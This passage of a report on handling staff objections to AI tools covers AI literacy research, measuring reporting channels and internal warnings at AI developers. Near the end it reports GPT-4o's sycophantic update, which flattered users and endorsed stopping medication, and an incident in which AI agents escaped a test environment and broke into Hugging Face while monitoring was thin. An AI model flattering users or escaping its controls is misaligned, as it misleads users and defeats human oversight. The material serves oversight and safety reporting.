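| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | Higher with lower literacy |
| 5 | 1,000 people online | Same statements as in Study 1 | Slightly higher with lower literacy |
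| 6 | 1,099 people online | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | Higher with lower literacy, but less so for objective tasks |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preferring AI to a person for ten tasks | Depended on the kind of task |

In the first study, a country with twice the AI literacy score of another was about six percentage points less receptive, or about four after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. The literacy score was crude, based on things like AI job titles and online courses. The other studies tested people with 17 or 25 questions. Among the students, willingness to use the chatbot was 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra correct answer, so the effect was modest there too.

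People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI even though, in Study 5, they thought it less capable and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. Tully and colleagues propose that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that their awe makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that a program writes a love poem by drawing on patterns in text is less impressed. In Studies 4 and 5, people with lower literacy agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically accounted for some of their receptivity.

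Study 7 tested the explanation by asking two groups to consider different tasks. People with lower literacy were again more receptive when the tasks seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but people with higher literacy were more receptive when the tasks were ones such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources.

This reversal matters because much workplace AI does the second kind of task, such as ranking patients or filling in a rota, which few people would find magical. Teaching nurses about AI might therefore make them slightly more favourable to a triage tool, as the deficit model predicts, and slightly less favourable to a chatbot that comforts patients.

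The participants were mainly consumers and students, who could choose whether to use AI, while a nurse often has to use what the hospital bought. Tully and colleagues also measured literacy without trying to change it, so their results can't show that training creates objections. But the results make it unsafe to assume that the people who object know the least about AI.

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) narrows the finding further by reanalyzing the Study 3 data separately for the five kinds of tool. For image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps, people whose literacy was one standard deviation higher had 32% lower odds of having tried them. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, which was not statistically significant. With different control variables, literacy was significantly linked to how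 often people used writing assistants, so the result for them is unstable. Writing assistants are the tools in the study that an office worker is most likely to have.

Careless answers might explain part of the pattern too. Someone who clicks at random will fail the literacy test and claim to use tools that most people have never tried. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, but these don't catch every careless respondent.

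By contrast, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive Leadership, Psychological Safety, AI Readiness, and Nurses’ AI Literacy*, cite earlier work in which nurses with higher AI literacy trusted AI more and accepted it more readily. They also surveyed 1,334 nurses at ten Chinese hospitals three times over six months. Nurses who felt psychologically safe rated their AI literacy higher in later surveys. Self-ratings partly measure confidence, and surveys can't prove that feeling safe caused the nurses to learn more. But people probably do learn more about a tool when they can admit that it confuses them. If so, a manager who treats objections as a sign of ignorance may leave staff knowing less about AI.

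### The case for training

The second premise is the easiest to defend, because training can raise AI literacy. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports on an exercise in which people play the part of a large language model in training. Afterwards they scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. They did better on data and AI concepts, but not significantly better on AI ethics or on recognizing when an AI was trying to persuade them. An organization therefore has to know which kind of understanding it needs from training.

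Some objections do rest on factual mistakes. Caseworkers in Douglas County, for example, believed that criminal records raised the risk score. A short explanation could have corrected this and left more time for their sounder criticism of the tool.

Other staff trust AI too much, and they need training more than the objectors do. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, cite several studies that link low AI literacy to over-reliance on AI tools. Among the 19 office professionals they interviewed, people learned a lot from colleagues, but some also took pride in removing every sign that they had used AI, which left their colleagues with less to learn from. A course in which staff discuss how they use a tool and how it has failed could help.

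Training can also improve reports. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 people in the United States scenarios based on real AI failures. Most knew about failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but participants often missed those that begin earlier, such as developers' misuse of data. A nurse who has learned that a tool can get worse after an update, or perform poorly on patients who were rare in its training data, knows to note the date and the kind of patient when reporting a problem.

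A good AI literacy course may lead staff to raise more objections. If a hospital teaches 200 nurses how its triage tool fails and complaints double the next month, the course may have worked well. A manager who expects training to reduce complaints would see the increase as a failure and cancel the course.

### What governments ask for

The US Department of Labor published a framework for AI literacy on February 13, 2026. It is voluntary guidance, as the law firm Ogletree points out, for employers, training providers, schools and state agencies. Girdley, in *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy*, lists its five subjects:

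- how AI works
- what it can be used for
- how to direct it
- how to evaluate its outputs
- how to use it responsibly

The framework also recommends teaching methods such as learning by doing and building lessons into people's work. According to Scaffold Initiative's *What the DOL AI Literacy Framework Requires*, the framework focuses mainly on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A course that follows it closely might teach a nurse much more about chatbots than about the alarm on her ward.

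The framework's supporters are open about wanting people to use AI. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOL Framework Prepares Workers for Human-AI Collaboration* quotes Megan Baird, a Labor Department official, who said every employee will need some AI literacy "for adoption to happen".

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. As first adopted, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI systems have enough AI literacy. Companies had to consider what staff already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the harm AI can cause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty on companies and have the Commission and member states encourage such training instead, so employers may need to check the wording now in force. The proposal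 kept the Act's separate training rule for people who oversee high-risk systems.

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, criticize the Labor Department's framework and three others, from Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They argue that all four teach people to be careful consumers of AI but don't teach them to question it or help govern it. Besides practical use, they would teach people how to question an AI system's assumptions and how to take part in decisions about it.

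The criticism seems right about the Labor Department's five subjects. A nurse who learns to evaluate outputs will find errors, but none of the subjects covers whom to tell or how to argue that the hospital shouldn't use the tool. Lund and Teel are less convincing about the cause. They say the institutions that write literacy courses are typically the ones that build AI, but their four examples come from public bodies and a university. They also spend more time on the politics of training data than on anything a nurse could use at work. She would benefit more from an hour on how her hospital's tool fails, when she may override it and who can switch it off.

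### What the organization loses

If the hospital responds to the nurse's report by sending her on a course and closing her case, nobody checks the 60 patients, so nobody finds out that the form has no box for blood thinners.

The hospital probably loses her next report as well. She told it about a patient in danger, and it told her that she needed to learn about AI. She may conclude that reporting achieves nothing and makes her look stupid. Her colleagues will hear about it, and some who have never reported anything will keep quiet too.

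The hospital also loses what she knows about her own department. Perhaps more patients with falls arrive at night because a nearby care home has no doctor after 8 p.m. The developer can't know this, and a standard course gives her no chance to mention it. The Cumbrian farmers had similar knowledge of fences and valley grass. Nobody had written it down, but the scientists could have learned it by asking.

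Finally, the hospital loses the record of who was warned. Suppose a patient with a head injury dies in June. An investigator looks for earlier warnings and finds only that a nurse completed a refresher course on the triage tool in March, which suggests that she was the problem. Colleen Taylor's email about robodebt, by contrast, still existed years later, so an inquiry could establish what she had reported and when. If a hospital offers training in response to a report, it should keep the report open under its own number and record the course separately.

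### When disbelief is unjust

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker too little credence because of prejudice. A standard example is police officers disbelieving a witness because of the witness's race. This wrongs the witness as someone who knows things, and the police also miss the truth.

Testimonial injustice means giving someone too little credence because of prejudice. A manager who doubts a nurse because her last five reports were mistaken may be giving her the credence she deserves. A manager who doubts her because a faulty log contradicts her gives her too little, but the mistake is an honest one. A manager commits testimonial injustice by doubting her out of a low opinion of nurses, when the manager would have believed a senior doctor who said the same thing on the same evidence.

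The deficit model can easily become a prejudice against people who object to AI. Fricker is mostly concerned with prejudice about social identity, such as race, gender or class, and "AI sceptic" is hardly an identity of that sort. But Fricker also thinks of prejudice as a judgement that resists evidence. If a manager takes a nurse's objection as proof that she doesn't understand AI, every further objection confirms that judgement, and nothing she says can count against it. In practice, the manager may also judge nurses and call handlers this way more readily than doctors and engineers.

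One person's motives are hard to prove, but a hospital can look for a pattern in how it handled past objections. It could take 40 of them, remove the names and job titles, and ask two reviewers to mark each one "investigate" or "train". If the hospital had often sent nurses on a course after reports that the reviewers marked "investigate", but had investigated similar reports from doctors, then rank probably affected whose reports were believed. A sample of 40 would reveal only a large difference.

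Lund and Teel draw on Fricker's other main idea, hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts to understand their own experience or explain it to others. A nurse who can say only that the tool has "been funny lately" may be in a similar position. A little training could help her be heard, as long as someone also looks into what she noticed.

### A test for when training is the answer

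Before offering training in response to an objection, a manager or intake officer can take four steps:

1. Name the mistaken belief in one sentence, and ask the person who objected whether they hold it.
2. Show them the evidence that it is mistaken. If there isn't any, the belief may be true and needs checking.
3. Ask whether they still object, and to what.
4. Investigate any safety claim in the meantime, without waiting for the first three steps.

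The first step rules out a lot of training. If an employee thinks the software records her between calls, someone can correct that belief, but "She doesn't understand AI" doesn't identify a belief to correct.

Suppose a call handler objects to transcription software because she believes it records between calls. Her supervisor shows her that recording starts and stops with each call, and she checks this against her own last shift. If she says that was her only concern, a five-minute explanation has settled the matter. If ten colleagues believe the same thing, a short session for everyone makes sense. The supervisor should also check whether a red light stays on between calls. That would mislead anybody, and changing the light would work better than training each new recruit.

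Now suppose the nurse says the triage tool ranks older people low because the hospital programmed it to save beds for the young. The officer shows her the developer's documents and the hospital's settings, which contain no such rule. She accepts this but points out that the tool still put a man on blood thinners at the bottom of the queue. If the officer had booked her on the course as soon as her explanation proved wrong, the officer would have missed the fault in the tool.

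The third step can mislead if the person gives in out of politeness or fear. Someone other than her manager should ask the question, and ask again a few weeks later, after she has used the tool more. If she can't explain the correction in her own words, she may have agreed only to end the conversation.

The fourth step matters most when the mistaken belief is obvious, because an investigation then seems least necessary. If the nurse's claim about the man on blood thinners is true, the next such patient could arrive before anyone finishes explaining the software to her. Someone can check his record that afternoon, while she learns that the tool has no rule about saving beds.

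## Measuring whether reporting channels work

Suppose the hospital receives 12 reports about its triage tool in spring and 24 in summer. The count alone can't show whether the tool got worse, nurses used it on twice as many patients, or nurses became more willing to report.

The number of reports can rise while the reporting rate falls. Pennsylvania hospitals must report both harmless and serious incidents to a state database. The Patient Safety Authority (2026), the agency that runs it, counted 326,672 reports from all facilities in 2025, 3.6% more than the year before. The preliminary rate for hospitals fell by 0.5, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days (one patient day is one patient's day in hospital). Neither figure shows whether care got safer. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, the agency's research director says a rise in reports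 more often means staff are recognizing and reporting more events.

### Edmondson's study of drug errors

In a 1996 paper, Amy Edmondson set out to test whether well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, the study covered eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that harmed patients and errors that could have. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days across the units.

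Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. She expected the units with better ratings to have fewer errors, but more were detected in them. The detected error rate correlated at 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff, and at 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed. The relationship remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

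She thought staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors, so the investigators found more of them. To check this, a second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine reports that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse there felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers of the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes.

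The results also fit this explanation when errors are separated by how investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, which don't depend on staff being willing to speak up, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Staff's stated willingness to report was not significantly related to the error rate. Edmondson also acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so it can't show that the open units were safer. Later research has not settled the matter. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety* (Augusto,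 Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 sources and concluded that psychological safety may connect good leadership to incident reporting, but most of the quantitative studies it covered had surveyed people only once.

Even so, the study is a good reason not to rank wards by how many AI failures they report. The hospital might reprimand the manager whose nurses are most honest, and the other managers would learn to keep their report counts down.

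### Useful measures and how people game them

A hospital can learn more from several measures together, because each is easy to improve without improving the channel.

| Measure | How to game it | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 1,000 uses of the tool | Ask staff for trivial reports | Separate reports by severity, and check that staff really use the tool |
| Share substantiated | Turn away uncertain reports, or close hard cases for lack of information | Count those cases too, and have someone else retest a few rejected ones |
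| Time to first reply | Send an automatic thank-you | Count only a reply from a person that addresses the claim |
| Share leading to a change | Count a refresher course as a change | Count only changes that someone later checked |
| Share of overrides with a reason | Make the field compulsory, so that staff click the first reason listed | Compare a random sample of reasons with the records |
| Retaliation complaints | Frighten people out of complaining | Compare the later shifts, appraisals and departures of people who reported with those of colleagues |
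| Gap between executives' and staff's answers | Have managers collect the survey | Ask both groups the same question anonymously |

Uses are hard to count because software may record one each time it displays a recommendation, even if nobody reads it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the hypothetical example of triage software that doctors find unhelpful. They may ignore it, and because people don't normally report poor usability, neither the developer nor a regulator hears of the problem. The log would show thousands of uses and no reports, just as it would for an excellent tool.

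Comparing reporting rates between organizations can also mislead. ASIC (2025), Australia's companies regulator, found a median of 0.22 whistleblower reports per 100 employees among 134 companies. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 among its own customers. Much of that difference may arise because the two count different things as reports and because NAVEX's customers have all paid for a reporting system.

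Thirty of the Australian companies received no reports in a year, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC says some of them may resolve problems early by other means, but advises companies with no reports to ask whether staff know about the channel and trust it. Companies with a dedicated reporting webpage had a median reporting rate of 0.32, against 0.05 for those without one, and the difference appeared in every size group. This doesn't prove that webpages cause reports, since companies that build one may also do other things well, but adding a missing webpage is an obvious fix.

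The share of reports that are substantiated needs particular care, because the best value is below 100%. At the hypothetical costs used earlier for the triage tool, a report was worth investigating whenever the chance of a defect exceeded 2%. A hospital that told its intake officer to aim for 80% substantiated would be telling the officer to discard many reports worth checking.

Averages can also hide the worst delays. The Australian companies took 49 days on average to complete an investigation, but the hospital could match that average and still leave some nurses waiting six months for an answer. It should track how long the slowest tenth of cases take as well as the typical case, and track urgent safety reports separately.

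About 3% of the Australian reports that qualified for legal protection included an allegation that someone had mistreated a whistleblower. A hospital with no such complaints may treat whistleblowers well, or its staff may be too afraid to report mistreatment. Comparing whistleblowers' later careers with those of their colleagues avoids this problem but requires knowing who reported, so someone outside the department should do it, with the whistleblowers' consent. In a small hospital, the comparison would reveal only flagrant retaliation.

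The WRITER survey found executives much more confident than employees about speaking up on AI, but it asked the two groups different questions. The hospital could ask everyone whether they agree that "If I reported a dangerous mistake by the triage tool, someone would look into it" and, separately, that "If I reported a dangerous mistake by the triage tool, I wouldn't suffer for it." Research on voice and silence treats these as two different beliefs. If 90% of executives but only 55% of night nurses agree with the second statement, the hospital would know to visit the night shift. In the Australian survey, 58% of companies had not asked employees for feedback on their whistleblower program or speak-up culture in the previous year.

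### Estimating what nobody reports

None of these measures counts the failures that staff never reported. To estimate them, a hospital can use the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must hold many more fish than the first catch.

In an invented example, staff report 12 failures of the triage tool over three months, and investigators confirm all 12. Reviewers who haven't seen those reports examine cases from the same three months and find 30 failures. Staff had reported 4 of those 30, or about 13%. If they reported the same share of all failures, the 12 they reported came from a total of 90.

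With so few matches, that simple calculation tends to come out too high. The Chapman estimate corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

(12 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1 = (13 × 31 / 5) − 1 ≈ 80

The channel caught 12 of about 80 failures, or roughly 15%. The two lists together contain 38 different failures, so about 42 escaped both.

This estimate is rough. The usual 95% range extends up to about 126 failures, and the true number can't be below the 38 that people found, so the channel may have caught anywhere from about 10% to 32%. If only three failures had matched, the estimate would have been 100, and with six it would have been 57. The hospital can conclude that the channel catches a minority of failures, but a rise from 15% to 20% next quarter wouldn't show that the channel had improved.

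The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same cases over the same period.
- Every entry is a real failure, and the hospital can recognize when two entries describe the same one.
- Appearing in one list doesn't make a failure more or less likely to appear in the other.
- No group of failures is likelier than the rest to appear in both lists.

The last assumption often fails, because serious failures are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose there were 140 failures, 20 serious and 120 minor. Staff report six serious and six minor failures, and the reviewers find ten serious and 20 minor ones. On average, three serious failures and one minor one would appear in both lists. The totals would be the same as before, with 12 failures reported by staff, 30 found by reviewers and four on both lists. The hospital would still estimate 80 failures and a capture rate of 15%,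 but the true capture rate would be about 9%.

| | True number | Staff report | Reviewers find | In both | Staff really caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Minor | 120 | 6 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| All | 140 | 12 | 30 | 4 | 9% |

When serious failures are more likely than minor ones to appear in both lists, the estimate overstates how well the channel works. A hospital with more data can calculate separate estimates for serious and minor failures, but one match among the minor failures is too few to rely on.

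The estimated total will instead be too high if nurses mostly report problems that leave no trace in the records while the reviewers mostly find wrong rankings, because the two groups will find few of the same failures. The estimate may also entirely leave out failures that neither group can see, such as when the tool ranks a patient too low and the patient gives up waiting, goes home and dies there.

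### What health-care reporting systems miss

The simpler half of this method, checking what share of independently discovered failures a channel had caught, has long been used in hospitals. Reviewers from the US Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general looked for harm among patients discharged in October 2018 who were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The inspector general's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals had missed half of the events these reviewers found.

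Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 events in 2023. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. Inspectors couldn't tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured, so the share missed could be as high as 65%. Severe events were no more likely to be in the hospitals' systems than temporary harm, so it isn't safe to assume that staff will at least report the worst failures.

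These figures also overstate how much harm staff reporting catches, because they include harm found in other ways. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and patient monitoring systems flagged 40%. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, examined only incident reporting systems and estimated that they captured 14% of harm events. The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that hospitals improved from 14% to 35%.

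The main reason hospitals gave for the missed events, accounting for 46% of them, was that staff had not considered what happened to be harm, rather than that they were afraid to report it. For another 18%, it wasn't the hospital's practice to record such events. AI errors could easily go unreported for similar reasons. If the form asks only about harm, a nurse who corrects a dangerous ranking in time has nothing to enter.

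Many captured events led to no investigation or improvement. Of the 48 captured events on which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Some of those improvements were staff training. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, but that hospitals reported only five.

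### Where AI failures disappear

The clearest official evidence on AI comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system. The VA gave its clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, which they used for tasks such as drafting clinical notes and summarizing patients' care. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) warned in January that the health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

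A fuller report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. It describes a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none, though the tools had very probably made reportable mistakes. The review cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5% rate of invented content, 44% of it serious enough that it might have affected a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected.

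Staff could still use the ordinary reporting system, but it had no category for AI. The VA's patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025 without getting a decision. A safety manager might also file an incident under what happened to the patient without mentioning the chat tool. The VA didn't label records that staff had written with AI, so reviewers looking for missed failures wouldn't have known which notes to read. As a result, the VA couldn't easily have estimated its capture rate.

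The VA had been more careful with its AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact", triggering testing and continuing monitoring. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, though many of the prompts staff shared did much the same job as the scribe. After the inspectors raised concerns, the VA planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognize AI-related events by April 2027.

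Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) searched its database and found very few reports that described AI as causing a problem. In most of the reports it sampled, AI had prevented or detected a problem, for example by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. AI may cause few problems there, or staff may not recognize the ones it causes. The agency notes that people may not know that a device contains AI, or may not mention the AI in their reports.

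Another reason to expect this imbalance is that AI displays an alert when it detects a person's mistake, but people have to notice the AI's mistakes unaided. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US hospital group, describes simulations in which doctors replied to patients using AI-written drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it.

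Adding a checkbox for AI to reporting forms is becoming the standard remedy. Duke Health is introducing one, and MedStar already has a similar mechanism. MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* describes a Medicare improvement activity in which medical practices create a reporting field for AI-related harm and near misses. Ratwani calls MedStar's mechanism "a weak solution" because staff may blame a problem on something other than the AI.

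The hypothetical hospital could do better by having its incident system automatically record which AI tools and versions had processed the patient's data, so that staff don't have to guess. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports also record the tool's input and output, what the user did next and, where possible, how many cases the tool handled. The hospital also needs a rule on when to report overrides, since clinicians may see rejecting bad advice as a normal part of using AI and so not report it. It could ask for a report whenever following the advice would have put a patient in danger.

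### A harmless drill

A test message can reveal a failure that nobody has complained about. The Pennsylvania agency describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms one Sunday night. When a test page didn't arrive, she tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none of them worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but other units hadn't reported it because they hadn't noticed it. Engineers had the alarms working again by 12:30 a.m.

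A hospital can test its reporting channels on purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023), guidance for prosecutors who are assessing a company, asks whether the company tests its hotline, for example "by tracking a report from start to finish". For the triage tool, a drill could work like this:

1. The safety department creates an invented patient in a training copy of the tool, an 82-year-old on blood thinners who has had a fall. It sets the copy to rank her last. Nothing in the training copy can affect a real queue.
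2. Before the drill starts, the department writes down what should happen and by when, such as a reply from a person within a day and a decision within a week.
3. A volunteer nurse reports the ranking through one of the hospital's channels, at an awkward time such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday.
4. An observer records who receives the report, whether its wording changes on the way, when it reaches someone who can act and what that person decides.
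5. The observer reveals the drill before anyone switches off the live tool or leaves a patient to deal with it. The hospital then removes the report from its statistics and fixes whatever delayed it.

For the emergency phone line, the caller should reveal the drill as soon as the person answering has explained what they would do. The hospital should tell staff in advance to expect drills, without giving dates, and shouldn't discipline anyone over the results. Otherwise staff may suspect that real reports are traps too.

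Repeating the drill makes it more informative. A healthcare assistant and a senior doctor could each report the same fault, to test whether rank changes the response. But even ten successful drills would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, by the formula for zero failures. A drill also tests only what happens after someone reports. The volunteer knows she is safe, so her report can't show whether a frightened colleague would have reported the fault.

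### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No reports for three months | The tool works, staff ignore it, or reports don't arrive | Whether staff act on its output; run a drill and review a random sample of cases |
| Reports double after a training session or software update | Staff recognize more failures, or the tool got worse | Failures per 1,000 cases in independent reviews before and after |
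| One ward sends most of the reports | It has more failures, or a manager who welcomes reports | The same number of cases from a quiet ward |
| Investigators confirm nearly every report | Staff report only what they can prove | Ask staff what they decided not to report |
| Investigators confirm almost none | Staff misunderstand the tool, or the tests can't find the fault | Have an outsider retest ten rejected reports |
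| Replies are quick but decisions are slow | The replies are automatic, or nobody has the authority to decide | Read 20 replies and follow the oldest open case |
| The same failure returns after a "change" | The change was only training, or the repair missed the cause | Replay the old cases and test new ones |
| Overrides fall sharply | The tool improved, or staff stopped questioning it | Recommendations that staff accepted, in a blind review |
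| Incident reports never mention AI | AI played no part, or the form and the staff don't identify it | Match incidents with the logs of AI tools |
| Executives feel much safer than night staff | Problems don't reach senior managers | Answers by shift and role, then visits to the least confident groups |

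## Warnings from staff inside AI developers

Testers and safety researchers at AI developers often know a model better than the executives who decide when to release it, so their employers can't plausibly wonder whether they understand it. A hospital might wonder this about a nurse who makes a vague complaint about its triage tool. Experts can still be wrong or have private motives, but in the best-documented cases, developers overruled them because other tests looked good or a release was due.

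### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users too much. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users, including one in which the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

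OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

1. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.
2. The company ran the update on fixed sets of test questions. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests it used before a launch measured sycophancy.
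3. Experienced staff chatted with the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
4. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.
5. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it launched the update on April 24 and 25.
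6. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule testers' "vibe checks".

The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' warning. People tend to like being flattered, so either a sycophantic model or a better one could have passed. OpenAI had also used user ratings to train the update, so it was partly judging the model by the same measure it had trained the model to improve.

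The testers' remark is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt that earlier updates were slightly off when nothing was wrong. If they felt this about every update, the company could learn little from the remark, but if they had rarely felt it before, the remark justified delaying the update by at least a few days.

### Sharpening "slightly off"

The testers had noticed a real problem but described it vaguely. An intake officer could have asked each tester to show the last reply that felt wrong, say what the old version would have written, and explain how that conversation differed from one that felt fine. Several testers might have shown conversations in which the model's reply praised a user's foolish proposal.

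Someone could then have given both versions the same 20 messages, each containing a bad plan or a false belief, and asked reviewers to pick the more agreeable reply in each pair without knowing which version wrote it. If the versions were equally agreeable, reviewers would have only about a 2% chance of picking the new one 15 or more times. The test might have taken a day.

Some staff may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the update too eager to validate users, and had created an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, asking staff better questions would have helped less, and the main failure was that OpenAI gave too little weight to what they said.

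### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers.

The document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 included measurements of sycophancy, which is public evidence that the company now tests for it. It is much harder to find out whether testers' impressions can now stop a launch. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update and what internal reports about sycophancy existed.

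An update that never launches leaves little public trace, so OpenAI may have kept this promise several times without outsiders noticing. It could show this by letting an outsider read a log of testers' objections and the decision on each. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar current project, in which the research organization Transluce works on site for six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. But a review of the tests won't necessarily show what happens when a tester disagrees with them.

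### Google's Bard

Google's staff gave much more specific warnings before the company launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar". One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had written in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

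Members of a review team also submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard wasn't ready. According to Bloomberg's sources, Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them. Gennai said instead that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

A limited launch can be a sensible response to a warning, but a disclaimer would have been a weak safeguard if the scuba answers were as bad as the tester thought. A diving instructor could have checked them in an hour. The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that vagueness isn't the only reason warnings fail, since Google still launched after its testers named the failure and gave examples.

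### A warning about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed senior executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time.

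OpenAI could easily have checked this warning by listing its test runs and counting how many had a working monitor. Later evidence seems to support the employees. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. However, OpenAI built those monitors after the attack, and a monitor that flags everything would also have flagged the break-in. A fairer test would also measure how often the monitors raise false alarms on ordinary runs.

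### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

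Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but didn't disclose its specific reasons for firing the three employees. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own accounts on social media and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

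Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

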